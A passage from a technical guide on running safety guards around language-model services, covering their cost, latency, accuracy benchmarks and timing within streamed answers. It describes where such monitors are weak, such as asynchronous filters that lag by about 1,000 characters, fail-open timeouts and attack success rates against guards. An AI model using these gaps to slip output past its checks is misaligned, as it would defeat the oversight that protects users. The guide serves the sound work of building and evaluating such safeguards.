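Some checks are free. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, API users pay nothing for the company's moderation classifier, and the calls don't count towards their monthly usage limits. OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed the current version as free on 21 September 2026. The classifier's categories are fixed, so it suits an operator whose own rules are close to OpenAI's. AWS doesn't charge for word filters or for pattern matching on personal information.

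The percentage a guard adds to the bill depends more on the choice of main model than on the choice of guard. With Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the main model costs $36,000 a day, and the $550 guard adds 1.5 per cent. With Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50, the main model costs $450 a day, less than the guard. A large general model is also expensive to use as a guard. Sonnet 5.5 would cost $13,000 a day to check its own traffic at the full input price, because it would read every conversation twice, along with the policy each time.

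An operator can also pay for a guard by the minute. AWS charges for imported models this way, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $0.11 a minute, or $165 a day for one copy running all day. For the same money, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, billed by the token, could process the input for about 360,000 requests a day. Below that volume, paying by the token is probably cheaper. AWS shuts down an imported model after five minutes without a call. This saves money, but restarting the model can take tens of seconds, so a service with little traffic must either keep it running or make an occasional user wait.

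### OpenAI's 16 per cent

Few companies disclose what share of their computing goes to checks, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a figure. It describes Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning guard, and reports that in some recent launches the share of total compute used for safety reasoning ranged "as high as 16%".

The 16 per cent figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI gives neither an average nor a figure for ordinary text chat. At launch, the company often uses stricter policies and a relatively large amount of compute for the guard, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in production. The figure may also come from images or video, since Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step for image generation and for the video model Sora 2.

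The phrase "safety reasoning" suggests that the figure excludes the small classifiers that select which content Safety Reasoner examines in areas such as biology and self-harm. It presumably also excludes training the guard and paying people to label examples. OpenAI does not define "total compute", which could mean all the compute for a launched product or only the compute used to serve users.

A check that takes 16 per cent of the total adds 19 per cent to everything else. On the same basis, the running example's uncached checks take 17 per cent of the total. The two figures are close by coincidence, because OpenAI's guard writes out its reasoning and, in some areas, examines only selected content. Still, its 16 per cent suggests that a large company has accepted, at least for a time, a check using about a fifth as much compute as the main model. Most operators should aim lower, usually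 by using a cascade.

### Costs outside the price list

Blocked requests waste some of the main model's work. If the output check stops 10,000 finished answers a day, the service pays about $90 a day for text that nobody reads. If the main model starts at the same time as the input check and a block arrives after 100 ms, the main model is still in prefill and has written nothing, so the service wastes at most the price of the input, or $40 a day for 10,000 blocks. tianpan.co says this is usually a great trade for the time saved, and these figures support that. A service that falls back to another model also pays for that model's answer.

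Retries are also cheap for the operator. When a user rewords a wrongly blocked request and gets an answer, the only extra expense is the first attempt, which costs less than a cent. The burden on users is greater. If rewording takes half a minute, 10,000 false blocks a day take up 83 hours of their time. Some users won't try again, and a post on tianpan.co argues that these silent departures are often the largest cost of a guard. The post gives no data for this, but an operator can check it by comparing how many users return after a block and after an ordinary answer.

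Labelling is the largest of these costs that an operator can easily estimate in dollars. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. At one minute per example, 20,000 labels take about 333 hours, and some of that work must be redone when the policy changes. A guard that reads a written policy removes the need for most of the training labels, but the operator still needs labelled conversations to measure its error rate.

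Human review costs far more than computing. AWS charges $0.21 for each judgement that a customer's own reviewers complete on its evaluation service, excluding their wages. In one AWS example, two reviewers each rate 50 prompts, and the human tasks cost $21.00 while the two models' answers cost $0.56. Running gpt-oss-safeguard-20b over 10,000 test conversations would cost about $3 at list price, compared with $2,100 in AWS fees alone for one person to label them.

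Misses are especially expensive to measure because harmful requests are so rare. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.04 per cent for self-harm. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 randomly chosen requests to find 100 harmful ones. Their fees alone would come to $52,500, about as much as three months of the hosted guard in the table. Operators can reduce this cost by having reviewers concentrate on requests that the guard scored as borderline, but that sample would contain few of the harmful requests that the guard scored as clearly safe.

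## Choosing the kind of checker

The cost estimates are based on using an 8-billion-parameter language model as the guard, but an operator can choose a checker that is far smaller or much slower. The table lists five kinds of checker, starting with the cheapest. The delays come from different test set-ups, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Kind | How it reaches a verdict | Typical delay | How the operator changes the policy | Where it fails |
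|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | Matches words, patterns or list entries | Under 1 ms | Edits the list | Meaning and context |
| Small encoder classifier | Computes a score in one pass | 8–15 ms | Labels new examples and retrains | Text unlike its training data |
| Fine-tuned small language model | Writes a short label or returns a score | 30–75 ms | Usually retrains | Policies unlike the one it learned |
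| General model given a policy | Reads the policy, then returns a label | About 100 ms for a small model, 900 ms for a frontier model | Edits the policy text | Fine distinctions, if the model is small |
| Reasoning guard | Writes out its reasoning, then a label | 0.7–10 s | Edits the policy text, if the guard reads one | Short deadlines and heavy traffic |

### Rules and small classifiers

A rule-based filter works well for things with a fixed form, such as payment card numbers or links to known phishing sites. The operator needs a trained model when the check depends on what a request means, as with the crime novelist's request.

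An encoder classifier reads the whole text in one pass and has no decoding phase. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called LEG, built in three sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters. One part gives the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and another marks the words that support the classification. Islam and Surdeanu timed LEG on an H100, one prompt at a time, and compared it with other guards, including a reasoning guard called GuardReasoner.

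| Guard | Kind | Parameters | Time per prompt | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | Encoder | 22, 86 and 304 million | 7.8, 8.3 and 14.6 ms | Measured by Islam and Surdeanu |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Encoder | 22 and 86 million | 9.2 and 9.5 ms | Measured by Islam and Surdeanu |
| DuoGuard | Small classifier | 500 million | 16.5 ms | Copied from the DuoGuard paper |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | Small classifier | 770 million | 32.0 ms | Measured by Islam and Surdeanu |
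| ShieldGemma | Fine-tuned language model | 2 billion | 57.9 ms | Copied from the DuoGuard paper |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned language model | 1 billion | 58.9 ms | Copied from the DuoGuard paper |
| GuardReasoner | Reasoning guard | 1 to 8 billion | 26.7 to 35.8 ms | Copied from the GuardReasoner paper |

The last row can't be right as a measure of one user's wait, although Islam and Surdeanu regard the comparison as fair because every figure comes from an H100. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per query, so it would have to write some 7,300 tokens a second to finish in 35.8 ms. The 35.8 ms figure is most likely an average over a large batch, in which each query took much longer but many finished together. In *REALGUARD* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues measured 792 ms per input for the same model, in batches of eight.

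Serving software can affect a guard's speed as much as the processor does. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports 180 ms for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 1.49 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. Liu and colleagues measured 29 and 74 ms for the same two models. The slower figures come from a general-purpose software library, and *ReasoningShield* recommends vLLM for practical use. Differences in hardware and text length may also have contributed. Published timings are therefore reasonable for comparing two guards in the same test, but poor for predicting the delay in another service.

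Most of these papers measure accuracy by F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A guard's F1 score, which is 100 per cent for a perfect guard, depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results for one version of a guard called ARBITER on two public test sets. On WildGuardMix, it blocked 6.2 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 13.7 per cent of harmful ones. On ToxicChat, both rates were slightly lower, at 5.2 and 12.2 per cent, yet its F1 score was 69 per cent, compared with 89 per cent on WildGuardMix. Only about 7 per cent of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, so false blocks make up a much larger share of everything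 the guard flags. F1 scores are therefore comparable only within one test set.

A small encoder can match much larger guards on text similar to its training data. The largest LEG, trained on the AEGIS 2.0 data set, scored 87.5 on that set's own test, against 86.8 for an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the same data. Results on unfamiliar text depend heavily on the choice of training data. On XSTest, a public test set whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, the 86-million-parameter LEG blocked 40 per cent of the harmless prompts after training on AEGIS 2.0, but only 5.6 per cent after training on WildGuardMix. An operator who downloads a small classifier should first test it on the service's own harmless traffic.

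An encoder also has difficulty with new rules. Islam and Surdeanu removed four topics from the training data and tested the classifier on them. It recognised violence and fraud about as well as before, but its F1 on copyright violations fell from 87 to 62. A request for violence probably resembles other harmful requests, whereas a copyright violation is harmful only because of a specific rule. Many company policies consist largely of such rules, so an operator would need new labelled examples for each one.

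### Small language models and written policies

A fine-tuned small language model used as a guard has a few billion parameters and writes its verdict in a few tokens. Liu and colleagues timed several of these guards in the same set-up, along with GuardReasoner and their own model, REALGUARD. The four guards below each have 8 billion parameters.

| Guard | Text written before or with the verdict | Time per input | F1 on requests |
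|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 tokens | 29 ms | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, lenient setting | 12 tokens | 64 ms | 83.7 |
| GuardReasoner | 285 tokens | 792 ms | 81.0 |
| REALGUARD | 15 tokens | 57 ms | 82.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard writes no reasoning, yet it scored higher than GuardReasoner on checking requests and took a twelfth of the time. On its strict setting it scored only 76.5, because it flagged many more harmless requests. A guard's setting can therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

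The main weakness of fine-tuned guards is that many learn one policy and apply it everywhere. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, tested this with unusual policies, such as banning tax advice or allowing slurs in a game. WildGuard scored 83.2 on ordinary safety tests but 68.8 on the unusual policies. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without this kind of safety fine-tuning, scored 77.4 on the ordinary tests and 78.8 on the unusual policies. Some fine-tuned guards are more flexible. One trained on AEGIS 2.0 scored at least 83 on both.

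Before choosing a guard, an operator should check whether it accepts a policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* groups guards by how much text the testers had to supply. They ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard with the built-in templates and no added policy, but had to write the policy or criteria for ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The firm ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, though the firm describes its analysis as independent. It concludes that no single guard is best, because the choice depends on whether a false block or a miss does the product more harm.

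A general model given a policy can check requests without safety training. Uber's guard works this way and answered in 95 ms. A larger model usually draws finer distinctions but takes longer, and if it runs behind another company's API, the operator can't control how long requests wait in the queue.

Decision models, a recent variation, return only a probability for each possible decision, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. TypeSafe sells one called Jev, and Microsoft released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, lists its uses as routing, classification, prioritisation, verification and workflow control, and warns that a faster decision is no improvement if it is wrong. The probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the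 texts scored at 0.9 break the rule.

### Two company benchmarks

The clearest test of fine-tuning against prompting comes from Airbnb. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) compares models on a check that the company runs before it publishes users' content. The check looks for violations of Airbnb's policy on pricing and payment transparency. It receives thousands of calls a minute and must return each score within 200 ms. False blocks are harmful because they stop legitimate content from appearing.

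Airbnb's candidate was a version of Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters, fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples from this one task. The other models received only a prompt of about 400 words. The test set had 10,000 weighted examples that the candidate had not seen in training. Airbnb ran the open-weight models on a single Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 and called the proprietary ones through their makers' APIs.

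Fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 from 56.3 to 90.2, about the same as the best proprietary models. The fine-tuned model had a median latency of 35 ms and a P99 of about 85 ms. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had medians of about 900 ms and P99s of several seconds, even with little reasoning, and more reasoning didn't make them noticeably more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 82%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 88. Almost a fifth of the requests it flagged were legitimate, and the only way to change the balance between precision and recall was to rewrite the prompt. Jev was the most accurate ready-made model under 100 ms.

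Gibson and Elmalaha then tried a 2,700-word prompt that included worked examples and common false blocks. The proprietary generative models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The models that met the deadline improved only modestly, so a better prompt did not make up for the missing training.

At thousands of calls a minute, the frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the single processor running the fine-tuned model, and cheaper proprietary models cost nearly five times as much as that processor. Below roughly 15 to 30 calls a minute, the frontier models were cheaper than the processor. The comparison used list prices and assumed a cache hit rate of 71 per cent, which was more favourable to the hosted models than the rate Airbnb saw in practice. The running example makes about 1,400 guard calls a minute, far above the break-even point, although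 its longer conversations would reach a processor's capacity at a lower call rate.

The authors have an interest in this result, since Airbnb's in-house framework produced the winning model. The scoring also helped their model slightly. Models that return a score were given their F1 at the best threshold, while most proprietary models were scored on a single verdict. Gibson and Elmalaha say that other measures rank the models almost identically, so this probably changes little. More importantly, the fine-tuned model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the task, and the frontier models had not. The benchmark is good evidence for a narrow, stable policy with plentiful labels, but weak evidence for a general chat service that has to recognise many kinds of harm.

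Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models inside companies, published its own benchmark on 2 October 2026. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. It is for engineers weighing the flexibility of a language-model judge against the reliability and portability of other guards. Red Hat has a more direct stake than Airbnb because it offers one of the products compared. An operator choosing between them should repeat the test on their own service's traffic.

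### What reasoning adds and what it costs

An operator might want a reasoning guard like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the hosted guard in the cost estimates, because it reads the operator's written policy on every call. An edited rule therefore applies from the next call, without retraining. For example, the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests exempts sensitive topics in fiction or news, so the novelist with the blackmail note should get an answer.

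OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the model on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under every policy. The 20-billion-parameter version got 43.6 per cent right and the 120-billion-parameter version got 46.3 per cent. The general models OpenAI built them from scored about 32 per cent, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2 per cent. Training a model to follow policies helps, but the guard still got at least one label wrong on more than half of the examples.

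One of the two limits OpenAI names is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels can still be more accurate. Published ToxicChat scores are consistent with this. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 79.9, while Islam and Surdeanu list 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model built for that task that answers in 32 ms. The two scores may come from different releases of the test set, so the comparison is only rough.

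The other limit is that the model takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI screens content with smaller classifiers first, and sometimes lets its internal reasoning guard finish checking after the user has seen the answer.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several ways to measure how much latency reasoning adds. Unrestricted reasoning, about 300 tokens long, added 170.7 per cent. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence of about 15 tokens reduced the added latency to 34.9 per cent.

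| Version of the guard | F1, ordinary safety tests | F1, unusual policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Free reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Trained both ways, run without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |

On ordinary tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as 300 tokens, and either gained less than a point over no reasoning. Longer reasoning helped mainly when the policy was unusual. The version in the last row is the most useful for operators with a short deadline. Sreedhar and colleagues trained it on a mix of examples with and without reasoning, then switched the reasoning off. It kept the full benefit on the ordinary tests with no extra delay. Training on only 5,000 examples with reasoning worked about as well as training on the full set.

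Reasoning slowed ARBITER by a much larger factor. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, then one that it is unsafe, then a comparison of the two, in at most 88 tokens. On one H100 it took 664 ms per prompt, against 67 ms for a version without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues used eight A100 processors and grouped requests into batches, which probably explains much of why their slowdown was 2.7-fold rather than tenfold. A service with little traffic, and therefore small batches, would probably see a slowdown closer to ARBITER's.

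It is uncertain whether ARBITER's extra 600 ms improves accuracy much. After training on AEGIS 2.0, it scored 87.1 on the AEGIS 2.0 test, compared with 83.9 for the version without reasoning. After training on WildGuardMix, it gained less than a point on the WildGuardMix test and scored three points lower than the version without reasoning on ToxicChat. Some of the improvement may come from ARBITER's new training method, which gives the final label more weight. Islam and colleagues did not try that method without reasoning, and with ordinary training the same two-sided reasoning scored only 77.8 on AEGIS 2.0, worse than no reasoning.

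Latent reasoning avoids most of the delay. The guard feeds its internal state back in as the next input a few times, instead of writing out its reasoning, and then gives its verdict. REALGUARD's 8-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 of these steps, while GuardReasoner wrote 269 tokens of reasoning. REALGUARD took 57 ms, compared with 792 ms for GuardReasoner, and scored about a point higher on average across three tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained the same model on labels alone. That version took 68 ms and scored two points lower, so the latent steps seem to have helped.

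Other groups report similar savings. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, matched GuardReasoner's accuracy while running 12.9 times as fast. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies the idea to ARBITER and reports a 19-fold speed-up for single requests on an H100. These guards are promising where the policy is stable, but Liu and colleagues leave changing policies for later work, so latent reasoning can't yet replace a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes its rules as input on every call. A latent guard also leaves no readable reasoning unless a second model writes an explanation afterwards, which raises the separate question of whether to trust that explanation.

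### A rule for choosing

The deadline comes first because it rules out slower checkers, however accurate they are. The choice among the rest depends on how often the policy changes and how many labelled examples the operator has.

| Deadline | Policy | Labels | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A fixed word, pattern or list | None | Rule-based filter |
| About 20 ms | Stable for months | Thousands or more, from similar traffic | Small encoder classifier |
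| 50–200 ms | Stable for months | Tens of thousands or more | Fine-tuned small language model |
| 100–200 ms | Changes often | Few | Small general model given a policy, with a one-token verdict |
| A second or more | Changes often, with difficult distinctions | Few | Reasoning guard, or a frontier model if traffic is light |

The numbers are rough. Sreedhar and colleagues got good results with 5,000 examples, OpenAI mentions tens of thousands, and Airbnb used hundreds of thousands. Every row also assumes a few hundred labelled conversations set aside for testing.

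The service in the running example is new, so it has few labels and its policy will probably change every week. Its input check has to finish within 100 ms. It should start with a small general model and a cached policy. A reasoning guard can label stored conversations overnight, when no user is waiting. Labelling 50,000 of them would cost about $15 at the list prices given earlier. People would have to correct a sample of the labels, because the guard makes mistakes too. Once the policy has settled, the operator can train a smaller model on those labels and switch to it if it makes fewer errors than the general model on conversations that people have labelled.

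## Deciding when the check runs

The service in the running example now has a guard that returns a verdict in 100 ms. How much of that delay a user notices depends on what the main model does in the meantime and how much text the service holds back until the verdict arrives.

### Four arrangements with the same guard

| Arrangement | Timeline | First text | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main model starts | The guard reads the request from 0 to 100 ms, then the main model starts | 700 ms | 10.7 s |
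| In parallel, answer held until the verdict | Both models start at 0. The verdict arrives at 100 ms and the first token at 600 ms | 600 ms | 10.6 s |
| On the answer, in pieces of 50 tokens | The main model finishes a piece at 1.6 s and the guard clears it at 1.7 s. Another piece follows every second | 1.7 s | 10.7 s |
| On the finished answer | The main model finishes at 10.6 s and the guard clears the answer at 10.7 s | 10.7 s | 10.7 s |

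Input checks run before or alongside the main model, and output checks run on pieces of the answer or on the whole answer once it is finished. A service that wants both chooses one timing for each, as Uber did.

Each guard check takes 100 ms in every row, but the wait for the first word ranges from 0.6 to 10.7 seconds. Nearly all of the difference is time the main model spends writing. Withholding a streamed answer can therefore delay the first word by a hundred times the check's own running time, and an operator who monitors only the guard's latency won't notice the delay.

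Shorter answers are delayed less. With the Azure trace's median answer of 41 tokens, the user would see the checked version after about 1.5 seconds, so holding back the whole text is reasonable for answers that short. Holding back the text also adds little delay when a program reads the output and does nothing until the last token arrives.

### Starting the main model before the verdict

When the input check runs in parallel and the service holds the answer until the verdict,

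time to first text = the longer of 600 ms and the check's running time.

The guard can therefore take up to 600 ms without delaying the first text, but some guards take longer. In *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, Arora (2025) timed the non-streaming version of Alibaba's guard at 1.0 to 1.4 seconds per call on a cloud service. The 0.6-billion-parameter version was only slightly faster than the 4-billion one, so most of the time probably went on network and serving overhead. With a 1.4-second guard, the first text would appear after 2.0 seconds if the check ran first and after 1.4 seconds if it ran in parallel.

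A reasoning guard that writes 238 tokens would take about 4.8 seconds. The user would see nothing until then, when about 210 tokens would appear at once. The answer would still finish at 10.6 seconds.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs the guard in parallel with the main model by default. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the main model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guard blocks the request. Setting `runInParallel` to false prevents both by making the main model wait for the guard to finish.

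Even if the verdict takes 4.8 seconds, 10,000 blocks a day waste only about $61 in tokens at the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier. Tools are a more serious problem because the service can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, the way it can discard unseen text. In the running example, the main model cannot call a tool before its first token at 600 ms, so a 100 ms verdict normally arrives half a second earlier. But if the guard call is stuck in a queue, its verdict could arrive too late. The service should therefore make every tool wait explicitly for the verdict, which adds no delay when the verdict is on time.

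OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when starting the main model is too costly or risky, and a parallel check when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. An operator can often combine the two by letting the main model write during the check but holding its tool calls until the check finishes.

There are few published measurements of parallel checks. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no added latency, but in an unusually slow setting. It used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on text that it cannot read. The main model, Llama 3 8B, ran on one Nvidia H200 processor and the guard ran on a second. Writing up to 200 encrypted tokens took so long that each of the three guards finished first. The paper did not test checks on the finished answer, because such a check can start only after the last token and adds its full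 running time to the wait.

Running Llama Guard separately required expensive extra hardware, with about 140 GiB of memory. It could instead share the main model's encrypted data without extra memory, but the server could then handle only eight requests at a time instead of sixteen. JBShield, a guard that uses the main model's internal activations, needed only about 5 GiB, but attacks succeeded just as often with it as with no guard, 11.0 per cent of the time on average. Llama Guard lowered that to 7.1 per cent. Because the verdict is encrypted too, the server can't read it and has to generate a full answer even to a blocked request.

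The result applies only partly to ordinary chat, because the guard has to finish before the first token in a streaming chat but only had to finish before the last token in the encrypted system. In the running example, a 100 ms guard easily meets the earlier deadline if it has its own processor.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, propose running the guard in parallel with the main model. If the guard finds a concern, the service interrupts the main model and restarts it with the guard's explanation in front of the request, instead of refusing. They timed only a serial version of this scheme. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, the serial version raised the average time from 841.7 to 864.2 ms when one request in a thousand was harmful, and from 802.2 to 868.6 ms when one in ten was.

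At the lower rate, second attempts are so rare that nearly all of the added 22 ms must be the guard's own running time. Running the guard in parallel would remove that delay, but it is less than 3 per cent of the total time. At the higher rate, running in parallel would save more, because the service could stop the first attempt early.

Several checks can also run in parallel with each other. Five 100 ms checks would then take about 100 ms instead of 500, unless one is slow. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks, especially ones that call outside services. It also warns of errors when a check modifies the request while others are running. A check that masks phone numbers, for example, should finish before the rest start.

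### Checking the answer in pieces

For an answer that the service checks in pieces,

time to first text = 600 ms + 20 ms × tokens in the first piece + the check's running time.

With smaller pieces, the first text appears sooner, but more guard calls are needed. The last column of the table gives the guard's computing as a share of the main model's, for an 8-billion-parameter guard that rereads the conversation and the answer so far on every call. These figures exclude the policy text.

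| Size of each piece | First text | Guard calls per answer | Guard's computing without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters, about 12 tokens | 0.95 s | 40 | 289% |
| 32 tokens | 1.3 s | 16 | 116% |
| 50 tokens | 1.7 s | 10 | 73% |
| 500 tokens, the whole answer | 10.7 s | 1 | 8% |

Without a cache, a guard that checks every 50 characters would use almost three times as much computing as the model it protects. If the guard's server keeps the KV cache between calls, the guard reads each token only once, and the figure in every row falls to about 8 per cent of the protected model's computing. An operator should confirm that caching works before choosing to check text in small pieces.

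The default interval between checks is 50 characters for agents on Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which describes a gateway that sends traffic to Amazon's guard, uses 50 tokens as its example.

Small pieces can also raise the bill for a hosted guard. If AWS rounded each 50-character piece up to a full 1,000-character text unit for Bedrock Guardrails, a 2,000-character answer would count as 40 units instead of 2. The content filters would then cost $6,000 a day for answers alone, instead of $300. An operator should find out how the provider counts streamed pieces before setting the interval.

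The pieces can differ in size. With a first piece of 10 tokens and later pieces of 50, the user would have something to read after 0.9 seconds, but this would take one extra call. Each check also has to finish before the next piece is ready, or the delays accumulate. With Arora's 1.4-second guard and one call at a time, a piece would need at least 70 tokens.

Guards trained on whole answers become less accurate when they judge fragments. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several guards and tested them on 1,000 answers, first with one check at the end and then with a check after every ten tokens. In the second test, an answer counted as flagged if any check flagged it. Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 92.4 to 85.5, and the non-streaming Qwen3Guard's fell from 93.4 to 88.1.

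One reason is that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, so false alarms accumulate as slow calls do. If the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per piece becomes about 1 per cent per ten-piece answer, or nearly 10,000 wrongly stopped answers a day in the running example. The real figure would be lower because consecutive checks read mostly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

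### Checking every token

A guard designed for streaming can judge each token without rereading the earlier ones. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Qwen3Guard that does this. The service sends the request to the guard and the main model at the same time. One small classifier on the guard's final layer judges the request. Another labels each new token of the answer safe, controversial or unsafe, taking into account everything before it. The guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labelled controversial or unsafe, so a single stray label doesn't stop the answer.

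To train such a guard, developers need to know where in a harmful answer the harm begins, but most public data sets label only the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues located the point automatically. At each token, they had several language models continue the answer and checked whether at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because models sometimes write something harmful after a harmless beginning, they also had a larger model judge the text up to that token without any continuation. They labelled the first token that failed both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

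Wei and colleagues show how much a token-level guard depends on its training labels. When they trained their own guard to treat every token of a harmful answer as harmful, it wrongly stopped 137 of 467 safe answers and missed 10 of 533 harmful ones. They then let the training labels shift gradually towards the point where the guard's own risk score rose. The new version wrongly stopped 38 safe answers and missed 31 harmful ones. That is still 8 per cent of the safe answers, far too many for a chat service, but the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower because the test used only answers to risky prompts.

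Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate when it checks an answer as it streams, because the rest of the answer isn't available yet. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version has an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the whole text. Both averages use whichever of the guard's strict and loose settings scored better on each test. Arora criticises this way of averaging because an operator has to choose one setting for all traffic.

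In a test with 813 answers, about 86 per cent of the streaming version's first flags fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. It had more difficulty with text that included the main model's reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8 per cent of cases.

Reading one token at a time uses processors as inefficiently as decoding, which was estimated earlier to take four times as much processor time per operation as prefill. At that ratio, an 8-billion-parameter streaming guard would take about 60 per cent more processor time per request than one that reads the request and finished answer in a single pass.

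Wei and colleagues' guard, ADTGuard, is a probe, a very small classifier (about 16 million parameters) that reads the main model's internal activations, so the service doesn't have to run a second language model. The service holds each token until ADTGuard has scored it. On an Nvidia A800 processor, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the check added 2.33 ms per token. Total time rose from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12.4 per cent, and the time to first token rose from 104 to 127 ms.

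The model in that test took about 19 ms to write a token, close to the running example's 20 ms. With the same overhead, the running example would show its first text after about 620 ms and finish at about 11.8 seconds. The user would wait a second longer for the last word than with a 100 ms check of the finished answer, but ten seconds less for the first. The estimate is rough because Wei and colleagues' main model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger model has larger activations to read. A probe also needs access to those activations, which customers using a model through an API don't normally have.

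Checking each token before release doesn't keep all harmful text from the user, because a single token is rarely harmful by itself and the guard often can't detect harm until some of it has been generated. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asked for jokes ridiculing someone's weight. The risk score rose as the jokes accumulated and passed the threshold at token 105. By then the service had released the first four jokes, and it held back the other six.

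A buffer gives the service time to withdraw text before users see it. Zhao and colleagues combined their streaming guard with CARE, a method that holds back 40 tokens. If the guard flags something, CARE deletes the recent text and has the main model try again, up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small model rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, which would take 1.4 seconds in the running example. The buffer would also delay the first text by 0.8 seconds for every user, even when the answer needs no correction.

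### Choosing among the providers' options

| Service | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks the request in parallel with the main model | Checks the request before the main model starts |
| Azure OpenAI | Buffers the answer and filters it in chunks | Streams the answer without a buffer and filters it asynchronously |
| Amazon Bedrock | Buffers the answer and scans it in chunks | Streams the answer and scans it asynchronously |

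OpenAI's default favours speed, while the defaults of the two cloud services favour checking text before anyone sees it. The settings also control different checks, input for OpenAI and output for the cloud services. An operator who moves an application from one service to another should set the mode explicitly.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that Bedrock's synchronous mode delays each chunk until the scan is complete but is more accurate. Microsoft introduced Azure's asynchronous filter to reduce latency by returning text immediately, but the filter's signal can lag by up to about 1,000 characters. In the running example that is 250 tokens, so the user could see half the answer, streamed over five seconds, before the service received the signal to block it.

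With an asynchronous check, the user may therefore read or copy part of an answer before the service can stop the rest and remove the visible part from the screen. This is often acceptable for rude language, but not for instructions that are dangerous as soon as someone has them.

Applications also have to handle a stream that ends in an error. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers whose data OpenAI does not retain may receive a block error partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI can also temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Checking past activity adds no delay to any answer, but it can only prevent later misuse.

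For the running example, the input check should run in parallel, with both text and tools held until it finishes. If the service might produce seriously harmful text, a good starting point for the output check is a small first piece followed by 50-token pieces. If the worst likely answer is only embarrassing, an asynchronous check is enough, and the first text still arrives at 600 ms.

### When the verdict is late or missing

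A service that waits for a verdict needs a timeout. If the timeout is 100 ms and 1 per cent of input checks take longer, 10,000 requests a day will not get a verdict in time. The service can fail open and answer them unchecked, or fail closed and leave them unanswered.

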